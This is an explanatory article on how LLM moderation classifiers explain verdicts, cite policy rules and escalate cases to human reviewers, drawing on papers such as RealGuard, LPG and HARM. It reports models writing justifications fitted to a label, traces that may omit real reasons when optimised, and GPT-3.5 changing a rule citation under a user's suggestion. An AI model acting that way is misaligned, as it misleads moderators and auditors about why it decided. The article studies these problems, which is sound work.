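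A platform could run its own version of a hint test. Meta's prompt template includes an account's stated country and follower count, so Meta could give a classifier the same post with different values in those fields. If the verdict changed and the trace never mentioned the field, the trace would have left out a cause of the decision. This test could detect unequal treatment that reviewers would miss when reading traces one at a time.

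### How training can turn reasons into justifications

Training can weaken the connection between a classifier's reasons and its verdicts. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct verdict before it wrote its rationales, and GuardReasoner's developers did the same with GPT-4o. A guardrail trained on these rationales learns from arguments written to support a verdict given in advance. Islam and colleagues object to this practice for that reason, and had ARBITER's base model argue both sides without being given the label.

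Liu and colleagues at Meta found a related problem in reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model only for the correct final label, which it could produce without explaining anything. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many became a few nearly empty phrases followed by "true" or "false".

The remaining explanations were not more reliable. A judge model found fewer factual errors in them as training continued, but mainly because the explanations were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model was increasingly writing justifications to fit the label, and that its reasoning was no better grounded in the content.

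Training the model on example answers first kept its reasoning in the expected structure, but the model then made more claims that the policy did not support. Its explanations still looked orderly, so this failure is probably worse for an auditor than a ten-word explanation, which anyone can see is inadequate.

Moderation has no tool that can check each step of an argument about a policy the way a compiler checks code. Liu and colleagues therefore added the reward for reasoning quality described earlier, which also encourages the model to keep writing full explanations. But the reward depends on a judge's approval, and the judge could approve a more elaborate justification for a verdict that the model reached in another way.

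OpenAI, by contrast, put no direct optimisation pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) cites a position paper, signed by the company and other AI labs, that urges developers to consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor models' reasoning. If developers reward traces for looking good, a model may learn to leave out its actual reasons when they look bad.

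OpenAI warns that the traces can misstate the policy if they are left untrained. Leaving the traces untrained doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In Meta's experiment, rewarding only the label still changed the explanations. For auditing, an untidy trace still seems preferable to one trained to satisfy a judge. gpt-oss-safeguard returns a rationale separate from the trace, so a platform can check the rationale for grounding before showing it to anyone, without altering the trace.

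### Explanations written after the verdict

The rationale comes after the verdict, so it can be faithful only if it accurately reports what led to the verdict. Even if researchers showed that a model's traces were faithful, a platform would still have to check that the rationales matched them. For the quoted slur, the reasoning in the trace might depend on the author having reported the account, while the rationale mentions only the quotation marks.

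Some newer guardrails separate the explanation from the decision completely. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail built from GuardReasoner that replaces all of the written reasoning with a few internal states, which are lists of numbers that no one can read. If someone requests an explanation, a second model writes one from the conversation and those states. The 8-billion-parameter RealGuard takes 57 milliseconds to decide, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, and an explanation adds about 245 milliseconds.

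The team also trained an explainer that saw only the conversation, not the guardrail's internal states. The table shows how often a judge model found each version's explanations acceptable.

| What the explainer received | 3B guardrail | 8B guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and internal states | 86.45% | 87.73% |
| Internal states only | 38.13% | 58.95% |
| Conversation only | 83.75% | 83.75% |

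The explainer given no information about how the guardrail had decided was rated almost as highly for acceptability as the one given that information. The ratings for "conversation only" are the same in both columns because a single explainer served both guardrails. A high acceptability rating therefore can't be evidence of faithfulness, since most of it comes from reading the conversation and writing a sensible comment. People who checked 386 explanations agreed with the judge's acceptability ratings about 95% of the time, so the result isn't just a quirk of the judge.

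In one example, a user misspelled the name of the heart drug digoxin and asked whether it was fatal. The chatbot replied that it was not, and RealGuard wrongly labelled the reply unharmful. The explainer then supported that label with the incorrect claim that the reply gave factual information without negative implications. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations need not be causally faithful.

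*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies a similar idea to ARBITER. Its guardrail skips the written reasoning and reconstructs a trace only on request. The reconstructions scored 0.83 to 0.89 for similarity in meaning to ARBITER's traces. These scores measure how well the new model can imitate ARBITER's reasoning, and they could be high even if the new model makes its decisions in a different way.

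### Judges that prefer sanitised explanations

Many of these studies use a language model to judge whether an explanation is good. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) found in *HARM* that such judges can prefer the less informative explanation for hateful content. They studied both ordinary language models acting as judges and reward models, which score text and often supply the reward used to train language models.

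The team had four language models explain 30,899 social media posts, at three levels of information. The first level included only the post. The second added how offensive people had found it, and the third added which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. The third level matters for posts such as the joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it, which relies on an unstated stereotype about race and unemployment.

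People ranked explanations for 200 posts by how faithful they were to the post. For offensive posts, 59% of the time they preferred explanations written with the stereotype to those written with only the offensiveness rating. The two reward models ranked explanations written with the stereotype higher in only 23% and 28% of cases, and four language models acting as judges did so in 11% on average. Sanitised explanations scored 37% higher on average.

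The human preference was modest, and annotators put all three levels in the expected order for only 21% of offensive posts, so the reward models were not contradicting a clear consensus. But they tended to prefer the opposite of what people preferred, apparently because they penalise text that mentions offensive ideas even when the explanation needs to. Vecchi and colleagues trained their own reward model, also called HARM, which preferred the explanations with the stereotype 79% of the time. It learned from rankings that assumed more information was better, so this figure shows that the bias can be corrected but doesn't show that HARM judges explanations reliably in general.

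In this study, "faithful" means true to the post, not to the classifier's decision. The result still matters for classifiers, because training one with such a reward model could teach it to avoid naming the stereotype that led it to flag a post. The person who posted the joke might then receive a notice about "insensitive content", which would be accurate but give them little to contest.

### What an unfaithful explanation is still good for

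A moderator can use a rationale without knowing how the model produced it. If the rationale for the quoted slur cites the exception and the words "I've reported the account", the moderator can check the exception against the policy and the words against the post. If they support the verdict, it is justified, however the model reached it. Na makes a similar point, and suggests pairing a label-only classifier with an explanation that takes little compute and is written only when someone needs an audit trail.

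Policy teams can use an explanation to improve their rules even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict. If a model produces a convincing argument that an exception covers a post that mocks someone, the exception is probably worded too loosely. But a fluent argument for a wrong verdict may also persuade the moderator who is supposed to check it.

If an explanation doesn't reflect how the classifier made its decision, a platform can't use it to predict the verdict on the next post, or to learn whether the classifier treats two dialects or countries differently. To find out, the platform has to change the input and compare the verdicts, which it can also do with a label-only classifier.

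## Whether the classifier cites the right rule

Anyone can check a policy citation against the policy, but most studies score only the verdict. In tests that deleted or replaced the relevant rule, some models, including one that usually cited the right rule, often gave the same verdict as before.

### What a citation can contain

Suppose someone on the forum writes, "Nobody wants you here, [slur]. Everyone, go and tell Dan what you think of him." The post breaks H1, which bans slurs, and H3, which bans urging other users to contact or insult someone. A classifier could cite the policy at four levels of detail.

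| Citation | Example | What the author can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | Hate | Learn the general subject of the complaint |
| One rule | H1 | Remove the slur, but still break H3 |
| Every broken rule | H1 and H3 | Correct or contest both points |
| The words of the rule | H3, "urge other users to contact or insult someone" | Compare the wording with the post |

Llama Guard stops at the category, while gpt-oss-safeguard can return a list of rules.

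A complete citation would also name any exception that decided the case. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images and text, divides policies into content rules, context rules and justification rules. Justification rules can change a rule's usual effect, as the forum's exception for reported slurs does, and they make up 28% to 39% of the rules in the benchmark's three groups of policies.

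### How a citation can be wrong

A classifier can cite a rule that does not exist. If it returns H7, the forum's software can reject the answer, because the policy stops at H3. An invented rule is harder to catch when it has a real number. The rationale might describe H2 as a ban on naming other users, for example, when the policy contains no such ban.

A classifier can also cite a real rule that does not apply. *LLM-Mod* (2024) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on posts from Reddit, where each community writes its own rules. One post mocked the song "He's a Jolly Good Fellow" and the people who sing it. The model flagged it under a rule against being rude to other users, although the poster had not singled out anyone in the community.

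Finally, a classifier can reach the correct verdict under the wrong rule. If it removes the post about Dan under H2, the ban on threats, the removal is right, and a test that checks only verdicts counts it as a success. But the author could appeal on the grounds that the post contains no threat, and the forum's statistics would include a threat that nobody made.

### How to score a list of rules

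The strictest measure is exact match, which counts a citation as correct only if it names every broken rule and no others. Precision and recall give partial credit. They work as they do for posts, but count rules instead:

Precision = correctly cited rules / all cited rules

Recall = correctly cited rules / all broken rules

The post about Dan breaks H1 and H3. Suppose the model cites H1 and H2. One of its two citations is right, so its precision is 50%. It found one of the two broken rules, so its recall is also 50%.

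| Rules cited | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H3 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| H1 | No | 100% | 50% |
| H1, H2 | No | 50% | 50% |
| H1, H2, H3 | No | 67% | 100% |
| H2 | No | 0% | 0% |

The verdict is correct in every row, so these answers all score the same on verdict accuracy. Precision matters most for a notice to the author, who shouldn't be accused of something they didn't do. Recall matters more to a policy team that wants to know how often people break each rule.

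Some tests avoid the problem by allowing only one rule per post. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that choose an answer from a list without writing any text. The data included Reddit comments, and sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. Mazzoni and Failla excluded 175 of the Facebook sentences because each fell under several parts of the policy and the models could choose only one.

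Mazzoni and Failla's main measure counts an answer as correct if it matches the label, which is either a specific rule or "no rules broken". Each rule-breaking Reddit comment is paired with a permitted one, so a model that always output "no rules broken" would score 50%. They therefore also measure the share of rule-breaking comments for which the model identifies the exact rule.

Jev generally chose the exact rule more often when it also received earlier decisions on similar posts, with the list of possible answers unchanged. These decisions helped Laya less consistently. A classifier can therefore cite a rule without writing any reasoning.

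### Where researchers scored only the verdict

In the LLM-Mod test, GPT-3.5 left alone 92.3% of 600 permitted posts and flagged 43.1% of 144 rule-breaking ones. It usually named a rule, but the researchers scored only whether it flagged the post. So it cited the right rule for at most 43.1% of the rule-breaking posts, and possibly far fewer. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, and the researchers or ChatGPT wrote most of the rule-breaking posts.

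The model found no violation in a post arguing about whether running is the best exercise, though the researchers thought it broke as many as three of its community's rules. But when they told the model that a post broke a particular rule, it could consistently identify the offending part and explain the problem. A model can therefore write a good justification for citing a rule that it would not have cited on its own.

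Dong and colleagues ask models to list every kind of violation in a comment, but they score broad categories such as religion and sexual content, so their results don't show whether a model can find the right clause. OpenAI tests models with several policies at once but doesn't score the individual rules within each policy.

### What happens when the rule is deleted

A model can produce a correct citation by deciding that a post is bad and then finding the most similar rule. Deleting that rule from the policy tests whether the verdict depended on it. If the forum dropped H3, a post that said only "Go and tell Dan what you think of him" would be allowed, so a model that still flagged it would be applying its own standard, even if it had cited H3 correctly before.

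Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran this test on three models. Two were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, one ordinary and one that reasons. The third was DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply custom policies.

Li and colleagues first deleted the whole policy. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and F1, which had been between 26.9% and 56.6%, fell below 6% for all three models, which now labelled nearly everything safe. The models were therefore using the policy in some way. Li and colleagues then restored the policy and deleted only the rule or rules that each unsafe text broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe".

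| Model | Verdict changed to safe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

The specialised guardrail did worst, possibly because it had learned what rule-breaking texts usually look like and flagged such texts no matter which policy it was given.

The figure for Qwen3-4B without reasoning may make the model look better than it is. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%, which suggests it missed many violations. A model that rarely flags texts will also call most of them safe after a deletion, so the test is fair only if it counts just the texts that the model flagged at first. This bias can't explain DynaGuard's low figure. It also doesn't easily explain the benefit of reasoning, since the reasoning version had twice the F1 and still changed its verdict more often.

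Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard on policies weakened its ability to reason about them. That may be true, but DynaGuard is larger than the two Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training. The test also depends on complete labels. If a text broke a second rule and the labels omitted that violation, the model would be right to keep flagging the text.

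Kazemi Rad and colleagues assess something similar by having a judge read AdaGuard's reasoning. One part of their rubric gives full marks only if the reasoning engages with the policy's particular wording, so that a different policy would lead to a substantively different analysis. A judge who sees the reasoning for only one policy has to guess whether the analysis would change, whereas a deletion test checks this by running the model on a different policy.

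### What happens when the rules are reordered

Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules without changing their wording. This should make no difference unless the policy uses order to set priorities. In the table below, consistency measures how much the verdicts on the same text agreed across orderings.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, reordered | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
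| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points, the largest fall. GuardReasoner, which wasn't built to read custom policies, gained 6.4 points, but the gain doesn't show skill, because a change in either direction means that the position of a rule affected the verdict. The reasoning version of Qwen was the most consistent and lost no accuracy.

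A platform that inserts a rule in the middle of its policy could therefore change verdicts on posts the new rule doesn't concern. It would be sensible to rerun a set of test posts whenever the platform changes the order of its rules, as well as when it changes their wording.

### Training a model to commit to a rule number

Li and colleagues built Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), which has to name the broken rule whenever it flags something. It ends each answer with "safe" or a phrase such as "unsafe, policy 3". Before that, it works through the user's intent and the relevant rules in ten internal states instead of written words.

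The training data contained about 40,000 examples. The team paired each example with a newly drawn list of rules, usually four to ten, in random order so that the model would not learn that certain positions in the list matter. Working from the correct verdict and rule numbers, a larger language model wrote the reasoning that LPG learned to compress.

The team reports scores only for LPG's verdicts, not for whether it identifies the right rule. The team notes that one of its test sets, GuardSet-X, makes it possible to measure this precisely because it ties each example to exactly one rule.

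On another test set, DynaBench, the team reordered the rules for half of the examples and deleted the violated rules for 30% of the unsafe ones. LPG's verdicts were right 72.2% of the time, and DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Requiring a rule number therefore gave no clear advantage on the test designed to show whether a model follows the rules. LPG did far better on GuardSet-X, at 96.9% against 81.7%, but it had trained on other examples from that dataset.

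### A correct citation with an unchanged verdict

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that LPG cited the correct rule 91% to 95% of the time when tested on rules about subjects such as data protection and finance. But LPG's verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced the correct rule with a permissive counterpart.

The researchers call this rule blindness. In one of their examples, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, but the company keeps it for 400. A guardrail correctly flags the case, but it still does so after the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

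LPG's high citation accuracy therefore shows that it can match a case to the relevant rule, but not that the rule determines the verdict. Its training may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues always included the broken rule in the list for an unsafe text, so the training data may have contained few texts that look harmful but break none of the rules supplied.

Sadhu and colleagues also built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to predict the answer. A simple version would have two rules, "posts must contain a link" and "posts must not contain a link", and two posts, one with a link and one without. Each post breaks one rule and satisfies the other, so a model that uses only the rule or only the post would do no better than chance. The fast detectors they tested failed, while step-by-step reasoning succeeded. This fits the deletion test, in which the reasoning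 version of Qwen did best.

Their audit also casts doubt on some existing benchmarks. A simple word-counting model that never saw the rules could rank a DynaBench violation above a permitted text about 98% of the time. A high score on the original DynaBench is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the policy.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides comparable evidence for images. People labeled the same images under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. Guardrails trained on one policy did much worse on policies they had not seen. This test, too, scores only the model's safe-or-unsafe label.

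### Rewarding the right rule

The training reward in *SingGuard* gives separate credit for the verdict and the rule:

R = 0.8 × verdict + 0.2 × rule

Each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Removing the post about Dan under H2 would score 0.8, so a wrong citation lowers the score far less than a wrong verdict does. This weighting is reasonable for blocking harmful content, but it gives the model only a modest incentive to cite accurately.

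When SingGuard reasons, it marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable before naming one, so an auditor can see which rules it considered. In its training examples, the answer comes from the first rule hit, so the model might cite only H1 for the post about Dan, although its output format allows several rules. SingGuard's accuracy figures for changed rules measure only whether the verdict is correct.

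*Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents another model, Hi-Guard, developed for posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Hi-Guard cites a path through four levels of categories, such as from "Minor" through "Inappropriate Behavior Involving Minors" and "Delinquent Social Atmosphere" to "Underage Drinking". The prompt defines each level.

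Hi-Guard's training gives the model 1 point for each correct level and nothing for an unrelated category. At level l, it deducts 2^(l−1) points if the model chooses a neighbouring category under the same heading. This penalty is meant to teach the model to distinguish rules that are easy to confuse. If the model gets the first three levels right but picks a neighbour of "Underage Drinking" at the fourth, its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 8) / 4, or −1.25. If it gets all four levels right, its average is 1.

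| Hi-Guard's results on risky categories | Seen in training | Not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 59.3% | 52.7% |
| Average recall | 80.5% | 59.4% |

Of the results here, these come closest to measuring citation accuracy on real social media posts, because the model has to choose the correct category as well as flag the post, though a category is less specific than a clause. They are much lower than Hi-Guard's overall accuracy of 84% to 87%, which is easier to achieve because 80% of the test posts were safe.

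A classifier can choose the correct category but give poor reasons for it. Hi-Guard assigned a studio photograph of children to the expected category for inappropriate clothing, but the explanation it generated was that the presence of any risk was unclear and caution was advisable. A citation score would count this as a success, even though a moderator would find little support for the category in the explanation.

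### How long a policy should be

OpenAI says early testing of gpt-oss-safeguard suggests an optimal policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. A policy that is too short lacks detail, and one that is too long may confuse the model, though it can still give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for different lengths and tells developers to experiment.

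For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each category to between 300 and 600 tokens, including examples. This could make the right rule easier to find, but the summary may drop exceptions that decide difficult cases. The classifier would also cite the summary instead of the full policy, so the platform would need to use the same rule numbers in both.

OpenAI reports that adding more policies to the same prompt causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". *SingGuard* similarly reports that checking content against each block of rules separately is more reliable than checking all of them in one prompt. As with CoPE, separate checks also identify the broken rule.

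The drawback is that a platform with 30 rules has to run the model 30 times. SingGuard reduced this computation by processing the post once and running the rule checks in parallel, each isolated from the others. With 30 rules, this made the smallest version of SingGuard more than five times faster on content with images. But none of the separate checks could determine which of two conflicting rules should take precedence.

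### Precedence and vague words

OpenAI advises developers to state which rule wins in a conflict and which violation is dominant when a post breaks several rules. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of policies supplied in the prompt, is stricter and requires each exception to give the numbers of the rules it overrides, the conditions that trigger it, and the standard that applies instead. The forum's exception would therefore have to begin "H0 overrides H1 and H2" and then state when a post may repeat a slur or a threat.

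OpenAI also warns against words like "generally" and "usually". *SafePyramid* excludes "inappropriate", "excessive" and "reasonable", and requires criteria that two annotators would agree on. This makes the test fairer, but real policies contain phrases such as Meta's "sensational context". A model that accurately cites the benchmark's clear rules may do worse on a policy that even its writers find hard to interpret.

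### When two rules fit equally well

An unrequested advertisement for a programming course, posted in a knitting group, could fall under either SP2.a (cold promotion) or SP2.b (irrelevant ads) in OpenAI's sample spam policy. Both rules lead to the same result, so either citation would be acceptable, but a test that allows only one answer would count the other as an error.

The choice matters more for a message promising money to people who recruit others. The sample policy lists pyramid schemes under SP3.b, but a later line puts anything involving fraud or financial harm under SP4, which also requires escalation. The citation would then determine whether a person reviews the message. A rule for which category takes precedence could settle this, and the policy team should probably write one before attributing inconsistent citations to the model.

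When no precedence rule applies, experts could list every acceptable citation for each test post, and the model would get credit for citing any of them. Experts may still disagree about the list. In the bus-harassment case, Meta's policy specialists and the Oversight Board reached opposite conclusions about the same exception.

A fair test would have at least two specialists choose rules independently and would report how often they agree. If they choose the same rule for 80% of posts, a classifier that matches one of them 78% of the time does about as well as the other specialist. If they agreed on 99% of posts, 78% would be a poor result.

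Questioning the model does not reliably settle a disputed citation. In the LLM-Mod study, GPT-3.5 first found no violation in a post asking how to study for a biology exam. When a researcher suggested that the post broke Rule 1, the model agreed. It withdrew the citation when asked how confident it was, and restored it when asked again.

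## When a case should go to a human moderator

Escalation means sending a case to a human moderator to decide. OpenAI claims that gpt-oss-safeguard can identify cases that need escalation, but none of the three output formats in its guide has a field for it. The model can escalate only if the policy explains when and how, so the policy's writers first have to work out why they want a person to decide.

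### Five reasons to escalate

| Reason | Example | Who could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or context | The Brazilian football post with the monkey emoji | A reviewer who knows the language and the setting |
| An unclear rule | A news video that may or may not have a "sensational context" | The policy team |
| Rules in conflict | Footage that Meta's public rule permits and its internal guidance forbids | The policy team |
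| Reasonable disagreement | A sarcastic remark that half of readers find abusive | Someone with the authority to choose |
| High stakes | An obvious threat that names a time and a place | Someone who can call the police |

Who should review a case depends on why it was escalated. If the rule is unclear, a frontline reviewer may be no better placed than the model to decide, because frontline reviewers have little discretion. The policy team can settle the question and write the answer into the rule, so that similar posts no longer need escalation. If context is missing, resolving one case may not settle later ones, because each new post may lack different facts.

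*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a case could belong to either class, from novelty, where it is unlike anything in the training data. A new kind of scam may be novel without appearing ambiguous, so the model could confidently label it harmless.

### How OpenAI's sample policy mixes the reasons

OpenAI's sample spam policy sorts spam into three levels, but their names switch from confidence to severity. SP2 is "Medium Confidence", SP3 is "Strong Confidence" and SP4, which covers fraud such as phishing, is "Maximum Severity". The policy calls for escalation only at SP4. If a case is unclear, the model should "downgrade severity by 1 and seek clarification".

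Suppose a message reads "Your parcel is on hold. Confirm your details here", and the model can't determine whether the link leads to a real courier. With clear evidence of phishing, it would choose SP4 and escalate the message to a moderator. Without that evidence, it drops to SP3, which the platform treats as ordinary spam, so no moderator sees the message.

The line that puts all fraud under SP4 supports the opposite conclusion, and the policy doesn't establish which line takes precedence. An unclear SP2 case would drop to SP1, a level that doesn't exist. The classifier also can't ask anyone for clarification.

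OpenAI's general advice in the same guide is better. It recommends an escalation path for ambiguous situations, especially those involving regional or language differences. A platform could follow that advice by separating the verdict from the reason for review:

`{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "SP4.a", "review": "missing_context"}`

Obvious phishing would get the same verdict with "high_stakes" as the reason, and the platform could send the two cases to different people.

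### How much doubt is enough

Reviewers can't check every post a classifier has some doubt about. Under Chow's rule, from 1970, the classifier declines to decide (the "reject option") and leaves the post to a reviewer when both automatic actions have a higher expected loss than review.

Suppose a wrongful removal costs 5, a missed violation costs 20 and a review costs 1. Let p be the probability that the post breaks the rule. The expected costs are:

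- Leave the post up: 20p
- Remove it: 5(1 − p)
- Send it to review: 1

Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than review when 20p < 1, which means p is below 0.05. Removing it has a lower expected loss than review when 5(1 − p) < 1, which means p is above 0.8. A person should review the post when p is between 0.05 and 0.8.

| Probability of a violation | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
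|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1 | Leave up |
| 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Remove |

The band is lopsided because a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, so even a post with a 10% chance of breaking the rule should be reviewed. A review can prevent an expected loss of at most 4, which happens at p = 0.2, where leaving the post up and removing it are equally bad. A platform should therefore not use reviews if each one adds a loss of more than 4.

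*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simpler version, in which both errors cost 1 and review costs c. A post then goes to review when p is between c and 1 − c. The classifier doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it puts each post on the correct side of the cut-offs. With c at 0.2, posts at 0.88 and 0.96 get the same decision because both are above 0.8.

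*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, only 43% of those scoring between 0.8 and 0.99 broke the platform's rule. A platform that treated these scores as probabilities would remove all of those posts, but at a true probability of 0.43 they belong in the review queue.

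The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 10% of cases wrong, whether or not the post breaks the rule, the cost of review rises to 1 + 0.1 × 20p + 0.1 × 5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 1.5p. The review band then shrinks to between about 0.08 and 0.54.

### Confident errors never reach a person

Yaldiz and colleagues found that a reasoning model may give about 95% or more of its verdicts a probability above 0.99. At most about 5% of posts can then score between 0.05 and 0.8, no matter how many verdicts are wrong.

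Suppose a classifier judges 10,000 posts and gets 600 wrong. About 500 posts get middling scores and go to review. If wrong verdicts are no more likely than correct ones to get a middling score, reviewers will see about 30 of the 600 errors.

Temperature scaling can move scores back into the middle band, for instance from 0.99 to 0.71. But it doesn't change their ranking, so reviewers would have to read many correct verdicts to find each error.

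Hu measured how many errors remain when the cases a model is least confident about go to people. The models answered without reasoning. The table gives the error rate among the cases left to the model.

| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

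Reviewing the fifth of items with the lowest confidence would catch 57% of Qwen's errors but only 25% of Llama's. A random fifth would catch 20%, so Llama's confidence is almost useless for choosing which cases to review.

### When the reviewer is less reliable than the model

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case sent for review. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an extension called learning to defer, in which the model also learns where the human is likely to be right. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the ordinary reject option when the human does equally well on every case.

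In the paper's medical example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that have no pigment. An ordinary reject option would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide even when its confidence is low.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the rule for the case in which all errors cost the same and asking the human costs nothing extra. The model should defer when:

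max P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

Here x is what the model receives, Y is the correct label and M is the human's answer. The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is correct, and the right side is the chance that the human's answer is correct.

Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of being right about a post in Portuguese. The post should go to a fluent reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but not to one who doesn't know the language and is right 55% of the time. Meta's routing fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese, so escalating it was not enough to correct the error.

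Learning to defer can also change what the classifier should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, one of which the expert judges perfectly. A simple classifier that tries to learn both may do badly on each, so it should leave that group to the expert and concentrate on the other. Madras and colleagues add that a model should defer less often on cases about a group the reviewers are biased against. They tested their method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, so we don't yet know how well a model can learn the strengths of a real moderation team.

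### Limited review capacity

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Posts arrive unevenly, and the number of reviewers at work changes, so fixed cut-offs can overfill the review queue at one hour and leave reviewers idle at another.

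When the queue is long, each extra case delays the others, and harmful posts stay visible while they wait. That delay adds to the loss from sending a case to review. If that loss rises from 1 to 2 in the worked example, the review band narrows from 0.05–0.8 to 0.1–0.6. Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that makes this adjustment continuously. It sends a post to review only if the loss that review could prevent exceeds the loss from delay, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, where reviewers always learned a post's true harm, the algorithm did much better than rules that ignored congestion.

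Reviewers can sometimes prevent more harm by checking posts that are not the most borderline. Suppose that posts of type A are equally likely to do a harm of 0.1 or a benefit of 0.1, while 90% of type B posts do a benefit of 2 and 10% do a harm of 10. Type A is exactly borderline, but if the platform leaves these posts up, the harm from the bad ones averages only 0.05 across all type A posts. Type B is beneficial on average, so the platform leaves those posts up, and the harm from the bad ones averages 1 across all type B posts. Review can therefore prevent 20 times as much harm per post on type B.

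### Comparing the signals for escalation

The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which models decide easy cases quickly and supply reasons to human experts on hard ones. A platform that works this way needs a signal that separates easy cases from hard ones.

| Signal | What triggers review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score band | The score falls between two cut-offs | Misses confident errors |
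| Sampled verdicts | Repeated runs of one model disagree | Misses errors that the model makes every time |
| Different models | Two or more models disagree | Misses errors that the models share |
| Stated "unclear" | The model chooses that answer | The model may rarely choose it |
| Policy instruction | The post belongs to a category reserved for people | Covers only cases that the writers foresaw |
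| Length of reasoning | The trace is unusually long | Measures effort, which may have other causes |

Hu tested agreement among five sampled answers as well as the token score and stated confidence. Agreement was the worst of the three at ranking errors in five of the six general-purpose models, and almost tied with stated confidence in the sixth. This fits Na's finding that a new reasoning trace rarely changes the verdict, since agreement can't reveal an error when all five samples give the same wrong answer.

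Models disagree for a different reason. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research by Gomez and colleagues in which classifiers of similar accuracy labelled the same content differently because of minor choices during development. The outcome then depends on which model the platform uses, which is a fair reason for review even if people would find the case easy.

A platform can also give one model two wordings of the same policy, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did when they drafted their own policy. If the verdicts differ, the rule is probably unclear, and the case should go to the policy team.

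Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, ran a small label-only classifier on 3,017 posts in English, and then on the same posts in a mixture of Tamil and English. The classifier allowed each post, flagged it or sent it to review, using cut-offs chosen on English text. Its action changed for more than a quarter of the posts.

| Language and escalation rule | Sent to review | Hateful posts allowed | Other posts flagged |
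|---|---|---|---|
| English, score band | 13.8% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Mixed, score band | 29.7% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| Mixed, one confidence cut-off | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Mixed, review if the two versions disagree | 35.5% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

For mixed-language posts, requesting review when versions of the same post got different labels left fewer hateful posts up than using a confidence cut-off. It also required fewer reviews, but wrongly flagged slightly more harmless posts. A platform would have to translate each post to use this method, and the test didn't account for the cost or errors of translation. Every method sent far more mixed-language posts to review than other posts, so people who write that way would face more delay and scrutiny.

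### Letting the model answer "unclear"

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, gave language models four possible answers: yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". A model answers "inconclusive evidence" when context is missing, and the case goes to a senior reviewer. It answers "inconclusive definition" when the policy has a gap, so the policy's owners can revise the guidelines. This separates two of the reasons for escalation that OpenAI's sample policy mixes.

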